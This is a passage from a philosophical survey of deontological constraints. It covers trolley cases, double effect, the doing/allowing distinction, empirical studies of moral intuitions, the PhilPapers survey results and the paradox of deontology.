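In Loop, the bystander needs the trolley to hit the workman, so the means principle forbids turning it, and double effect seems to forbid it for a similar reason. But Kamm thinks the bystander may turn the trolley *because* it will hit the workman without turning it *in order* to hit him. The bystander turns it to get it away from the five, and goes ahead only because the workman's body will stop it from coming back. On her view, the bystander still may not give the trolley an extra push to make sure it reaches him. If this distinction is sound, a defender of double effect could use it to permit turning the trolley. Thomson took Loop to show that the means principle cannot explain these cases, since an extra bit of track cannot make a major moral difference. Someone who accepts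 the principle can answer that the extra track matters because it makes the bystander need the trolley to hit the workman.

The accounts also differ on whether a bad motive can make an act wrong. Suppose that a driver turns the trolley only because the man on the side track is an enemy he wants dead. He intends the death, so the act seems wrong under double effect. Kamm thinks it is still permissible for him to turn the trolley, and that his motive affects only the moral worth of what he does. The means principle fits this judgement better, because the driver does not need his enemy's body to save the five.

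The Gas case is a problem for both double effect and the means principle. Making the gas seems wrong, even though the sixth patient's death is a side effect and nobody uses him. The means principle also leaves out many ordinary killings. A careless driver who kills a pedestrian has not used the pedestrian, so a theorist who relies on this principle must explain in some other way why such killings are wrong.

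Critics complain that agent-centred theories are self-absorbed, because they require people to avoid doing wrong themselves even if the world becomes much worse. A patient-centred theorist can say that the surgeon should refuse because the young man has a claim over his own body, which seems a better reason than concern for the surgeon's own moral record.

### Can people escape a prohibition by redescribing their aims?

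The surgeon might say, "I only intend to remove his organs, and I would be delighted if he somehow survived." Jonathan Bennett made a similar point about the pilot who wants to terrify the enemy. The pilot needs the civilians only to *seem* dead until the war ends, so their deaths are not part of the plan. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because the intended effect is so close to the harm that separating them seems like a trick. McMahan explains in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) that the traditional doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive" if we count as intended only what the agent strictly needs.

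A related worry is that people could escape the prohibition by adopting a different aim. A doctor who wants a patient dead might give the same injection with the aim of relieving pain. This would work only if we could choose our reasons at will, which is doubtful. The doctor can say that the injection is for pain relief but may not be able to make that the actual motive.

Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to solve the problem of closeness by changing what the doctrine forbids. On his version, it is especially hard to justify deliberately involving someone in our plans to serve our purpose when this will harm them. The surgeon need not intend the young man's death, but does intend to cut him open. The pilot intends the bombs to fall on the civilians. Quinn argued that in making such choices, we presume that the victim is available for our purposes. This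 seems a better explanation than one that depends on whether the death was part of the plan, and it brings double effect close to the means principle.

Critics doubt that Quinn's explanation matches our judgements. Reibetanz (1998) objects that people can do some of the acts we consider permissible for the same reasons that Quinn finds offensive. If those reasons make an act wrong, Quinn must condemn acts that the doctrine was supposed to allow. Another objection concerns a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his friends. Shelly Kagan observed that if someone else shoved the soldier onto it, we would say that this person intended the harm. It seems we should say the same when the soldier jumps, yet we admire him. Quinn could answer that the soldier does not presume that anyone else is available to be used, and that his version of the doctrine only makes such acts harder to justify.

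Our judgements about intention may not be independent evidence either. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. Suppose a man turns a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. We may be inclined to say that he meant to kill the workman, though the death contributes no more to his plan than it does in Trolley. If moral disapproval affects what we call intended, a defender of double effect cannot simply use our judgements about intention to explain the disapproval.

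### Is doing harm worse than allowing it?

James Rachels argued in 1975 that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and lets him die. The cases differ only in that one man kills and the other lets die, and Rachels thought that Jones behaves just as badly as Smith.

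The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports several replies. Kamm doubts that the cases are morally equal. If the only way to bring the child back to life were to kill the man responsible, she thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Kagan rejects the distinction himself, but he objects to Rachels's inference because a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases may make a difference in another.

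Quinn's answer seems the most useful, because it allows that Smith and Jones are equally bad. According to the doctrine, doing harm is harder to *justify* than allowing it. Neither man has any justification, so Rachels's pair of cases does not test the doctrine. Quinn compares the right to keep the police out of one's home with the right to keep other people out. Entry by the police is easier to justify, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by anyone else.

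Kagan's own challenge is to say how doing harm differs from allowing it. One suggestion is that we merely allow a harm if it would have happened even if we had never existed. But imagine a king whose younger brother squanders his inheritance and starves after the king refuses to feed him. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and lived. By this test, the king killed him, though he seems only to have let him die. If we ask instead whether the harm would have happened had the king *acted* differently, every failure to rescue counts as doing harm and the distinction disappears.

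Bennett distinguished doing harm from allowing it by counting the ways a person could have moved. If I hold someone's head under water, most other movements would have left them alive, so I do the harm. If I fail to rescue a drowning swimmer, most of my other possible movements would not have helped, so I allow it. It is hard to see why this count should matter morally, and Bennett thought it does not. He suggested that killing usually seems worse than letting die because it is usually easier to avoid.

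But the count also gives the wrong answer in some cases. In one of Quinn's examples, *any* movement by Henry will trip a motion detector and set off an explosion that kills Bill. If Henry waves his arm, he seems to kill Bill, although almost every other movement would have killed Bill too. So Bennett may have shown only that a different distinction is unimportant.

In a companion paper with the same main title, Quinn defended the distinction between doing and allowing harm by appeal to rights. If others were allowed to injure or kill me whenever they stood to gain more than I would lose, my body would not really be mine. It would belong to the community, to use as the general interest required. For my body to be mine, my say over what happens to it must sometimes override other people's greater needs.

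Frances Howard-Snyder replied that many other rules would also give people some say over their bodies. We could give priority to rights concerning the upper half of the body, for example. Quinn had to explain why rights should protect against *doing* harm in particular.

Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, tries to supply the explanation. Bob has a poisonous snake bite and will die unless he gets to hospital. A boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped. Bob could stop it with his car, but then he would not reach the hospital in time. Most people think he may drive on. But if the boulder is instead blocking the road, and Bob can get past only by pushing it down a slope onto Victor, most people think he must not push it, even though he will die if he doesn't.

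On Woollard's account, Bob does harm if his behaviour is part of the sequence of events that leads to the harm, and merely allows it if his behaviour is only a background condition. The absence of a barrier is normally a background condition. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards Victor, and a car that would stop it happens to be in its path. If the car is Bob's and he drives it away, he withdraws his own protection and allows Victor to die. But if the car is Victor's, Bob removes protection that belonged to Victor, so he does harm. Kamm similarly emphasises that someone we let die loses only the life they would have had with our help.

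This lets Woollard explain why the distinction matters. My body would not belong to me if other people could damage it or demand the use of it whenever they needed to. The constraint against doing harm protects me from the damage, and the permission to allow harm protects me from the demands. This answers Howard-Snyder much better than Quinn did. An act-consequentialist can still deny that our bodies belong to us in this sense, and say that we should control them only when that leads to the best results. But that is a lot to give up, and Woollard does not claim that our authority over our bodies is unlimited. We can have that authority even if others may sometimes override it.

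### Why may a bystander turn the trolley?

If killing is harder to justify than letting die, it is more puzzling that the bystander may turn the trolley. In 1985, Thomson proposed that this is permissible because the bystander makes an existing threat to five people threaten one instead, and does so by means that do not themselves violate that person's rights. Turning a trolley onto a side track would wrong nobody if it missed the man there, whereas pushing a man off a bridge would wrong him even if he landed safely. Thomson admitted that it was not clear to her why only redirecting threats should be exempt.

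Thomson changed her mind in *Turning the Trolley* (2008). She imagined a bystander with three options: to let the five die, to turn the trolley right and kill one workman, or to turn it left and die. She argued that the bystander may not sacrifice the workman to save the five when the bystander could sacrifice their own life instead. But nobody has to give up their life to save five strangers, so the bystander may let the five die. Thomson then argued that the bystander still may not kill the workman if there is no left-hand track. The bystander would be forcing on the workman a sacrifice that the bystander would refuse to make, and the workman has not agreed to it. The driver's position is different, because a driver who does not turn the trolley kills five people. Thomson concluded that Foot had been right.

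William FitzPatrick replied in 2009 that morality cannot demand such extreme self-sacrifice, but that there is still a compelling reason to reduce the number of deaths. Kamm makes a similar point with a life preserver. If I need it to stay afloat, I may keep it, though five other people will drown. If I do not need it, I may throw it to the five rather than to one other person who wants it just as much, even though I would be imposing a loss on him that I would not accept myself. Since this is a case of letting someone die, Thomson could still object to *killing* the workman, but she would have to rely on the difference between killing and letting die, and not on the bystander's unwillingness to make the same sacrifice.

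Kamm's objection about the driver is a more serious problem for Foot's explanation. Suppose the driver can avoid running into the five only by pressing a button that topples a heavy man off a bridge into the trolley's path. The driver must kill either five people or one, just as in the original case, so Foot's explanation seems to imply that pressing the button is permissible. Yet pressing it seems as wrong as pushing the man by hand. If so, whether the agent may kill the one depends on how that person is killed, and not just on whether the agent would otherwise kill the five or let them die.

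Kamm's own explanation, the Principle of Permissible Harm, depends on how the death is related to the rescue. It allows harm that results from the greater good itself, or from something that partly constitutes it, but forbids harm that comes directly from a mere cause of that good. Turning the trolley is permissible because its movement away from the five is itself their being out of danger, and that same movement kills the workman. In Gas, making the gas is impermissible because it is only a cause of the five patients' recovery, and it releases the fumes that kill the sixth. The principle also forbids toppling the heavy man, because both the toppling and the harm to him would be mere causes of the rescue.

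The principle can permit an act that kills someone even if the act doesn't redirect a threat. Suppose the five are sitting on a giant turntable and we swing them out of the trolley's path, but their weight in the new position starts a rockslide that kills someone else. Kamm thinks we may do this, because the death results from the five being safe.

This principle fits the common judgements about Trolley, Fat Man and Gas, and Thomson's original judgement about Loop. But it is far from obvious why the difference between causing a rescue and constituting one should matter so much. Kamm accepts that a principle must reflect some morally significant idea as well as fit the cases. She suggests that in the permissible cases one person takes the place of others as the victim of a harm, while in the impermissible ones we subordinate that person to the others. This is a version of Kant's concern about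 treating people merely as means, but it permits turning the trolley in Loop, even though the rescue depends on hitting the man.

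## Can judgements about imagined cases be trusted?

Kamm and other philosophers test a principle by asking whether it fits what people think about Trolley, Fat Man and similar cases. If those judgements are unreliable, fitting them does little to support a principle. Act-consequentialists would gain from showing that they are unreliable, because these judgements are the main evidence against act-consequentialism. Psychologists have put trolley cases to many people, and some have drawn conclusions about which moral theory we should accept.

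### How widely do people share these judgements?

Everyone Thomson asked thought it wrong to push the man off the bridge, but about half the people in a far larger sample disagreed. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports the answers of 70,000 visitors to a website. Each visitor saw Fat Man, Loop and the bystander version of Trolley in random order and chose what "the man in blue" should do. In all 42 countries, people were most willing to sacrifice the one person in Trolley and least willing in Fat Man. Averaged across countries, 81% chose the sacrifice in Trolley, 72% in Loop and 51% in Fat Man.

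The visitors were volunteers and not typical of their countries. Of the roughly 20,000 who described themselves in an optional survey, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. The 51% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what people in general think about Fat Man. The preference for Trolley over Fat Man is better supported. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of this research, reports that Bago and colleagues (2022) found it in all 45 countries where they ran a laboratory study.

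The share of people who accept the sacrifice varies much more. Awad and colleagues found that people in China and Japan accepted it much less often than Americans did. Acceptance was also higher in countries where people can easily form new relationships (correlations of 0.67 for Trolley and 0.64 for Fat Man). Awad and colleagues suggest that where friends are hard to replace, people avoid opinions that make them look untrustworthy. Earlier experiments had found that people who endorse the sacrifice look less trustworthy. Acceptance also varies among small, remote societies. People in the Yalimo valley in Papua favoured the sacrifice less than Canadians did, but *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance among a farming population in Nicaragua.

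The shared ordering makes it unlikely that philosophers or Western culture invented the difference between Trolley and Fat Man. It doesn't show that the difference is morally important, since people across cultures also share optical illusions. If social pressure affects how many people condemn the sacrifice, we have some reason to doubt the condemnation. But we can't infer from a correlation between countries why any particular person objects to pushing the man.

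### Do people do what they say they would do?

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets gave people a choice that seemed real. The experimenters told each participant that in 20 seconds a machine would give a very painful but nonlethal shock to a cage of five mice. Pressing a button would send the shock to a cage with one mouse instead. No mouse received a shock, and the experimenters explained this afterwards. A second, smaller group only heard a description of the set-up and said what they would do. *Of Mice, and Men, and Trolleys* (2018), an earlier summary by Roets, Bostyn and Sevenhant, reports a sample of 208.

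People who only imagined the choice were twice as likely to decide against sparing the five mice as those who thought it was real. Participants who favoured good outcomes in a separate set of trolley-style dilemmas were more likely to say that they would press the button, but no more likely to press it when the choice seemed real. Answers to those dilemmas did predict how much doubt and discomfort people felt when making the seemingly real choice. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, a reply to critics, Bostyn and Roets (2019) calculated that the real-choice study had at least a 97% chance of detecting an association as strong as the one in the hypothetical group, so a small sample probably does not explain the result.

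This is a bigger problem for psychologists who want to predict behaviour than for deontologists, who use imagined cases to find out what people should do. Someone who presses a button under time pressure may be acting wrongly. The experiment also resembles Trolley rather than Fat Man, because the button redirects an existing threat. Most deontologists think redirecting a threat is permissible in such cases, even when the victims are people. To test a constraint, the experimenters would have had to let participants save five mice by using the sixth.

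Changing a case's setting can affect people's judgements even when nobody has to act. An earlier study found that people's verdicts on a trolley case depend on the role of the person acting. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2014) moved the same problem to a more familiar setting, and the effect of the role reversed. This reversal should make us cautious about relying on a single version of a case, and especially about fine distinctions between agents, such as Thomson's between the driver and the bystander.

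### What does a trolley answer measure?

Someone who says we may push the man off the bridge may care a great deal about saving five lives or may just not mind much about killing, and we can't tell which from a single answer. Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski addressed this problem in 2013 by pairing each ordinary dilemma with one in which the harmful act does not have the best outcome. For example, pushing the man might save five people only from bruises. Anyone who cares about outcomes or about not harming should reject the act in this second case, but the two concerns conflict in the ordinary dilemma.

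Their model assumes that outcomes determine a person's answer with probability *U*. When they do not, an aversion to causing harm leads the person to reject the act with probability *D*. The chance of rejecting the harmful act is then:

- (1 − *U*) × *D* when the act has the best outcome;
- *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D* when it does not.

Subtracting the rejection rate in the ordinary dilemmas from the rate in the companion cases gives *U*, which we then use to calculate *D*. Suppose Ann and Bob each reject the harmful act in 40% of the ordinary dilemmas. In the companion cases, Ann rejects it 90% of the time and Bob 50%. Ann's *U* is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and her *D* is 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Bob's *U* is 0.1, and his *D* is about 0.44. In an ordinary trolley experiment they would look equally "utilitarian", but Ann cares more than Bob both about outcomes and about not harming people.

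The deontological answer to Fat Man is to do nothing, so a person who always prefers not to intervene will give that answer without caring about any moral rule. Gawronski and colleagues later addressed this problem with the CNI model (consequences, norms, inaction), which adds cases where a norm requires action. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* addresses it with realistic dilemmas, such as whether to buy stolen financial records to convict tax evaders. In some dilemmas a rule favours acting and cost–benefit reasoning counts against it, and in others the reverse is true. Its main finding is that people rely more or less on moral rules depending on how past decisions turned out. If so, some apparently deontological judgements may partly reflect experience of what works.

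Utilitarians such as Peter Singer believe that we should give the interests of distant strangers the same weight as our own. Guy Kahane and colleagues object that Fat Man does not test whether anyone believes this. They distinguish *instrumental harm*, a willingness to hurt some people to help more, from *impartial beneficence*, an equal concern for everyone's good. They found that instrumental harm correlated with psychopathic traits and impartial beneficence with empathy. Conway, Greene and others replied in 2018 that answers to sacrificial dilemmas do reflect some concern for the greater good once we separate it from a weak aversion to harm. Both findings could be correct, since someone might want five people to live rather than one and still have no interest in giving money to strangers.

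Psychologists often call an answer "utilitarian" simply because it accepts the sacrifice, so an experiment that explains such answers may not explain why anyone becomes a utilitarian.

### The 2001 brain-imaging study

Joshua Greene and colleagues proposed that our moral judgements come from two competing kinds of mental process. On this *dual-process* hypothesis, emotional processes produce typically deontological judgements, and slower, less emotional reasoning produces typically consequentialist ones. We calmly compare five deaths with one when we imagine turning the trolley, but a strong emotional reaction overrides that comparison when we imagine pushing the man.

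Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, describes two experiments by Greene and colleagues, with nine people in each. The participants lay in a scanner that tracks blood oxygen, a sign of brain activity, and read 53 to 61 dilemmas, about a third of which had nothing to do with morality. They had up to 46 seconds to read each one and press a button for "appropriate" or "inappropriate". The trolley case was the driver's version, in which even Thomson, in 2008, thought turning the trolley was easy to justify.

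The experimenters called a moral dilemma *personal* if the act would seriously injure a particular person or group, and the injury would not come from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else. They summed this up as "me hurt you". Fat Man is personal and Trolley is not. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in several brain areas associated with emotion, and impersonal ones produced more in two areas associated with reasoning and working memory.

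Greene and colleagues also reported that people took 6.8 seconds on average to approve of the act in a personal dilemma and 5.0 seconds to reject it. This seemed to show that people who approved had to overcome an emotional reaction. But the personal dilemmas included cases such as pushing an unpleasant boss off a building to be rid of him, which nearly everyone quickly rejected. When the experimenters left such cases out, they found no reliable difference in time.

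Cases like that of the boss are also poor examples of the disagreement between deontologists and consequentialists, since a consequentialist would condemn the murder too. Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five moral philosophers to classify the dilemmas, and a majority thought that only 15 of 41 offered a choice between a deontological option and a consequentialist one. *How Large Is the Role of Emotion in Judgments of Moral Dilemmas?* notes that all the personal dilemmas seem to involve physical harm, but only half of the impersonal ones do, so the difference in brain activity may be a reaction to imagined violence and not to a type of moral judgement.

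Later studies gave the hypothesis some support. In 2008, Greene and colleagues found that doing a demanding mental task at the same time slowed people's consequentialist answers to difficult personal dilemmas, but not their deontological answers. If the hypothesis were right, we would also expect the task to make consequentialist answers less common, but it did not. Other researchers found that people with damage to a brain area involved in emotion more often approved of the harmful act, though these patients also had damage to an area that Greene associates with reasoning. Greene's own team found that activity in one emotional area was associated with consequentialist answers. Berker thinks that something like the dual-process hypothesis may still be true, which seems a fair reading of the evidence.

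### Do deontological intuitions respond to irrelevant features?

Singer and Greene think that these findings give us a reason to distrust deontological intuitions. Their argument needs more than the claim that emotions produce them, because emotions may help us to notice what matters. Berker sets out their best argument in four steps:

1. The emotional processing behind deontological intuitions responds to whether a harm is personal or impersonal.
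2. Whether a harm is personal or impersonal is morally irrelevant.
3. So this processing responds to morally irrelevant features.
4. So deontological intuitions, unlike consequentialist ones, carry no weight.

Singer supports the argument by suggesting that our reactions to violence are a product of evolution. For most of human history, people could be violent only at close range, by hitting, strangling or using a club, so we developed strong reactions against this sort of violence but not against throwing a switch. Singer thinks it does not matter whether a killer uses an ancient method or one invented in the last two centuries.

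If "personal" means that the agent touches the victim, the second premise seems undeniable but the first is doubtful. Deontologists object to lying and breaking promises, which involve no violence. Those who believe we must not use people as means will think that dropping the man through a trapdoor in the bridge by remote control is just as wrong as pushing him. Deontologists also accept some violent acts. In a variant of Kamm's turntable case, swinging the five out of the trolley's path rams the turntable into a bystander and kills him. Kamm thinks this is permissible, though it is a clear case of "me hurt you". Greene now accepts that his original definition does not work.

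In 2009, Greene and colleagues offered another explanation, suggesting that people object most to an intended harm when the force comes from the agent's own muscles. Berker points out that many of their participants did not believe that pushing the man was certain to save the five, and that those participants were more likely to condemn pushing him. Some of them may have thought it was a bad gamble. This is a problem for both sides, since a deontologist who uses such reactions as evidence also has to assume that people accept the case as described.

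If we replace "personal" with a more accurate description, such as starting a new threat or using someone's body without consent, the first premise becomes more plausible and the second becomes much less plausible. Deontologists think these features matter a great deal. Singer and Greene could deny that they do, but they would then be relying on the moral claim in dispute.

The last step has a separate weakness, because even if deontological intuitions respond to something irrelevant, consequentialist ones may be no better. A deontologist can say that people who just count the lives at stake overlook the separateness of persons. To show that only deontological intuitions are faulty, Singer and Greene would need an argument against this objection, since brain scans cannot refute it.

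Berker concludes that neuroscience contributes nothing to the argument. We can delete the word "emotional" from the first premise without weakening the argument. The argument depends on which features people respond to and whether those features are morally relevant, and the second is a moral question. Singer and Greene agree that they need a moral premise, so they are not trying to derive an "ought" from an "is".

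Berker seems right about brain scans, but experiments can still help with the first question. We might all agree that touching the victim is morally irrelevant, and then learn from an experiment that it influences our judgements. Then we should trust our reaction to Fat Man less. But this would not undermine the whole case for constraints, since it is hard to believe that we would approve of Transplant if a machine did the cutting.

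### Are consequentialist intuitions any safer?

Arguments from evolution do not clearly favour consequentialism. Singer writes that the intuition behind it does not seem to be an outcome of our evolutionary past. But humans evolved the abilities to sympathise and to compare numbers, so it would be surprising if evolution had no influence on the thought that five deaths are worse than one. Richard Joyce and Sharon Street have developed more careful arguments from evolution, but their arguments apply to consequentialism too. Joyce concludes that all our moral judgements are unjustified, and Street concludes that all our value judgements would be unjustified if there were moral facts independent of our attitudes.

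Greene has since defended a different argument, comparing the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. He associates talk of rights and duties with the automatic settings and impartial weighing of costs and benefits with the manual mode, as Bioethics Today's *Cognitive (neuro)science and bioethics* explains. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), he argues that automatic reactions are unreliable for problems of which we have too little evolutionary, cultural or personal experience. This argument avoids Berker's main objection because it does not require us to decide first which features are morally relevant.

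The argument requires some way to tell when a moral reaction has been successful. A driver learns from crashes, but people who disagree about Transplant also disagree about what would count as a mistake. The argument also seems to apply unevenly to the cases, since killing one person for the benefit of others is a familiar kind of act even if trolleys are unfamiliar. And careful reasoning has to start from something. If I calculate that pushing the man will result in four fewer deaths, I still need a reason to think that the calculation settles what I should do. Sidgwick relied here on an intuition about what is good from the point of view of the universe, a point of view that few people have much practice in taking.

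### What do philosophers think?

Some people hope that experts will do better than the public. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, invited 7,685 philosophers to take a survey in 2020, and 1,785 of them (23%) completed it. Most of the respondents worked in English-speaking countries and in the analytic tradition. They could accept or lean towards more than one answer. These are the percentages for the three relevant questions:

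| Question | Answer | Accept or lean towards | Chose only this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative ethics | Deontology | 32% | 20% |
| | Consequentialism | 31% | 21% |
| | Virtue ethics | 37% | 25% |
| Trolley | Turn the trolley | 63% | 63% |
| | Don't turn it | 13% | 13% |
| Fat Man | Push him | 22% | 22% |
| | Don't push him | 56% | 56% |

No theory has a majority among philosophers, but they agree more about the cases. Many of those who would not push the man are not deontologists. Some must be consequentialists, since consequentialists outnumber the people who would push him.

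These verdicts are not entirely stable. Among philosophers who would not push the man and who gave a definite answer about Trolley, 84% of those who saw Trolley first would turn the trolley, compared with 67% of those who saw Fat Man first. Bourget and Chalmers tested many other pairs of questions and rarely found such a strong order effect. Support for turning the trolley also fell over time, from 75% to 67% among philosophers who took part in both 2009 and 2020. Thomson's change of mind may have persuaded some of them, but Bourget and Chalmers did not ask for reasons.

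If well-informed people who have thought hard about a question remain divided, each has some reason to be less confident, but the disagreement does not show that the theories are equally good or that no answer is right. We also cannot simply follow the majority on Fat Man, because philosophers read the same papers and teach the same examples, so 975 votes against pushing are not 975 independent pieces of evidence. Bourget and Chalmers do not claim that their results are a guide to the truth, because it is unclear whether philosophers' views tend to converge on it.

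Giving more weight to specialists would not obviously help. In the same survey, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion believed in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers, and many of the believing specialists may have chosen the subject because they already believed. Something similar could be true in ethics. Consequentialists were considerably more likely than others to say that we should push the man (the correlation was 0.42). Their judgement about Fat Man may have led them to the theory, but if they accepted the theory first and applied it to the case, their verdict gives it no independent support. The same applies to a deontologist who refuses to push because a principle forbids it.

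## Why not break a rule once to stop others from breaking it more often?

Even if most people are right about Transplant, constraints face an objection that does not depend on how reliable our judgements are. Suppose the five patients are dying because other people tried to murder them. A constraint against killing still forbids the surgeon to operate, although operating would mean one killing instead of five. On Portmore's definition in *Consequentializing Constraints*, a moral view includes a constraint against a kind of act if it prohibits us from performing one such act even to prevent two or more other people from each performing a comparable one. But if killing is so bad, why is it wrong to kill once when doing so would mean fewer killings? Philosophers call this the *paradox of deontology*.

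### Is it irrational to respect a constraint?

Nozick raised the problem for his own view, asking whether it is irrational to care about rights yet refuse to violate one when violating it would prevent more extensive violations. His answer depends on what it means to care about rights. A judge who agrees to rig one trial to stop five colleagues from rigging theirs has the aim that unfair trials should be rare, while a judge who refuses may simply believe that no judge should hold an unfair trial. Bruns (2021) points out in *The Paradox of Deontology* that Nozick's question is awkward only for people who have the first judge's aim, which deontologists need not have.

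Scheffler argued that deontologists must prefer that no violations occur, because otherwise they could not explain why people may not violate rights for selfish reasons. But if our goal is that no violations occur, and it is rational to choose whatever achieves a goal better, we should commit one violation to prevent five.

Lippert-Rasmussen's *In What Way are Constraints Paradoxical?* (1999) offers two answers. One is that the surgeon can't achieve the goal of no violations either way, and having as few as possible is a different goal. This seems weak, since people who want no violations usually want fewer if they can't have none. The better answer is that believing in constraints doesn't commit someone to any view about which states of affairs are valuable. I can think it wrong to lie without having the goal that there should be few lies in the world, so refusing to tell one lie to prevent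 five doesn't frustrate any goal of mine.

That answers the charge of irrationality, but Bruns separates this charge from a second one, which he calls the *value paradox*. Suppose the surgeon refuses because of something that fewer killings would not promote, such as having clean hands. The refusal is then rational, but it seems callous to care more about clean hands than about five people who are about to be murdered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes a "virulent" form of the paradox, the charge that some rights-based theories are incoherent, from a moral form that applies to every kind of deontology.

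### Agent-relative duties

The most common reply is that the duty not to kill is agent-relative, as the duty to keep a promise seems to be. If I have promised to meet Jane for lunch, I can't excuse my absence by saying I was making sure two other people kept their lunch appointments. On this view, the surgeon's duty is about the surgeon's own conduct, so the surgeon does not violate it when other people commit five murders.

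This reply removes the incoherence but revives the complaint that agent-centred theories are self-absorbed. *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability* (2020) advises deontologists not to base constraints on agent-relative value, because a person who let a catastrophe happen for the sake of such a value would seem to be protecting their own moral purity. It proposes basing constraints on limits to what we are accountable for instead, but admits that the same objection seems at first to apply.

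The reply is less convincing when all the killings would be the agent's own. Thomson's repentant surgeon, who poisoned the five patients, would kill fewer people by operating, but Thomson still thought this wrong. Because of cases like this, Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, makes constraints relative to times as well as agents, so the surgeon's aim is to avoid killing *now*.

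That gives Thomson's verdict, but it is harder to justify. It was already hard to see why the surgeon's own conduct should matter more than five lives, and it is even harder to see why the surgeon's conduct this afternoon should matter more than their conduct over a lifetime.

### Should people minimize their own violations?

Deontologists agree that I may not kill one person to prevent you from killing five, but Côté (2021) notes that they disagree about whether I may kill one to prevent myself from killing five. In *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations*, he argues from consistency over time that we should minimize our own violations. Matthew Hammerton similarly concludes that if there are constraints, they are "maximizing rules", which require each person to comply with them as much as possible.

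An example shows why consistency over time might matter. Ann has promised to drive Bob to the coast on Monday. On Sunday she learns that if she goes, she will be stranded there and break promises to five other people on Tuesday. Looking at the two days together, she sensibly plans to let Bob down. But if her duty on Monday is only to avoid breaking a promise that day, she must drop her plan when Monday comes, though she has learned nothing new, and she will then break the five promises on Tuesday.

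Most people would tell Ann to let Bob down, but promises are fairly easy to override, and killing may be different. In Kamm's case, a driver can avoid hitting five people only by pressing a button that topples a heavy man onto the track. The driver would be killing someone either way, yet pressing the button still seems wrong. A deontologist could also be consistent in the opposite way, by refusing on Sunday even to *plan* to kill one person on Monday. Consistency requires our plans to match our acts, but we need a further argument to show that both should aim at the fewest violations.

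It also matters why the later violations will happen. If I will kill five people on Tuesday only because I will choose to, I have a third plan, which is to kill nobody. My prediction that I won't follow it is a poor excuse for killing someone on Monday. The repentant surgeon no longer has a third plan, because the patients have already swallowed the poison. Côté's conclusion is most tempting in cases like the surgeon's, which are also where it conflicts most sharply with Thomson's judgement.

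### Persons as inviolable

Kamm and Nagel defend constraints by appeal to the status of the people they protect. If the surgeon were permitted to kill the young man to prevent five murders, it would be permissible to kill any of us, including the five, for that purpose. If it is forbidden, all of us are *inviolable* in this respect. This status depends on what others are permitted to do to us, not on what they actually do, so the five keep it even when they are murdered. Killing the young man would save their lives without making anyone more inviolable, so concern for this status gives the surgeon no reason to kill him.

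This reply easily handles cases where the violations are the agent's own. If the surgeon could kill the young man to make up for five poisonings, the young man would be equally violable whether the poisoner was the surgeon or a stranger. Nobody can accuse the surgeon of moral vanity either, since everyone has this status and has reason to respect it. Bruns defends a version of this view that gives our moral standing priority over what happens to us.

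Kamm suggests two reasons to believe that people are inviolable. The first is that the world is in a sense better if it contains more important creatures, and that being inviolable is itself a benefit to us. Lippert-Rasmussen is suspicious of arguments that infer what is true from what would be best. It would be good if we were immortal, but that is no evidence that we are. Nagel thought that such an inference might be acceptable in ethics even though it is plainly bad elsewhere, but his view is hard to assess without some independent reason to trust the inference. Kamm's second reason is that people have properties such as a rational will. One-year-olds, however, may lack a rational will, and few deontologists would want to leave them unprotected.

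Even if inviolability is valuable, it limits what others may do to save people. If the surgeon may operate, people are more violable but also more *saveable*. It is not obvious that being inviolable makes a creature matter more than being saveable does. The five patients might reasonably say that they would give up some of their status for a few more decades of life. The value paradox therefore returns as the question of why status should matter more than survival.

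### The agent's relation to the victim

Steuwer (2023), in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, again focuses on the agent, but bases the constraint on the agent's relation to the would-be victims. The surgeon who refuses to operate can then be thinking of what he owes the young man, and Steuwer argues that this answers the charge of excessive self-concern.

He also argues that it explains why we may not minimize our own violations. The repentant surgeon's case seems difficult, because the surgeon has wronged the five patients by poisoning them and stands in a relation to all six people. A comparison with theft may help. A thief who has robbed five people owes them their money back, but may not rob a sixth person to repay them. Similarly, the surgeon owes the five a rescue, but the young man's organs are not the surgeon's to give.

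The comparison works only if the young man already has a claim over his body that the others' needs do not cancel. So we would still need an account of rights like Quinn's or Woollard's. The relation between agent and victim would explain why the surgeon in particular must respect the claim, but not why the claim is so strong.

### Can we refuse to count the other violations?

One can also resist the paradox by denying that five wrongs are worse than one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Brook the view that each wrong is a wrong to somebody, and nobody suffers the sum of five wrongs. If so, the surgeon who refuses does not allow anything worse to happen. This holds even if the five wrongs would be the surgeon's own, so Brook's view also leads to the same conclusion as Thomson's about the poisoner.

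But nobody suffers the sum of five deaths either, so this reply seems to lead to Taurek's view that numbers do not count, which few deontologists accept.

Deontologists could say instead that wrongs, unlike harms, do not add up. Preventing five murders would then be like preventing five deaths from disease, which deontologists already think does not justify the killing in Transplant. This would help them, because the paradox would add nothing to the original disagreement. But they need a reason for treating wrongs differently from harms, and the separateness of persons does not give them one.

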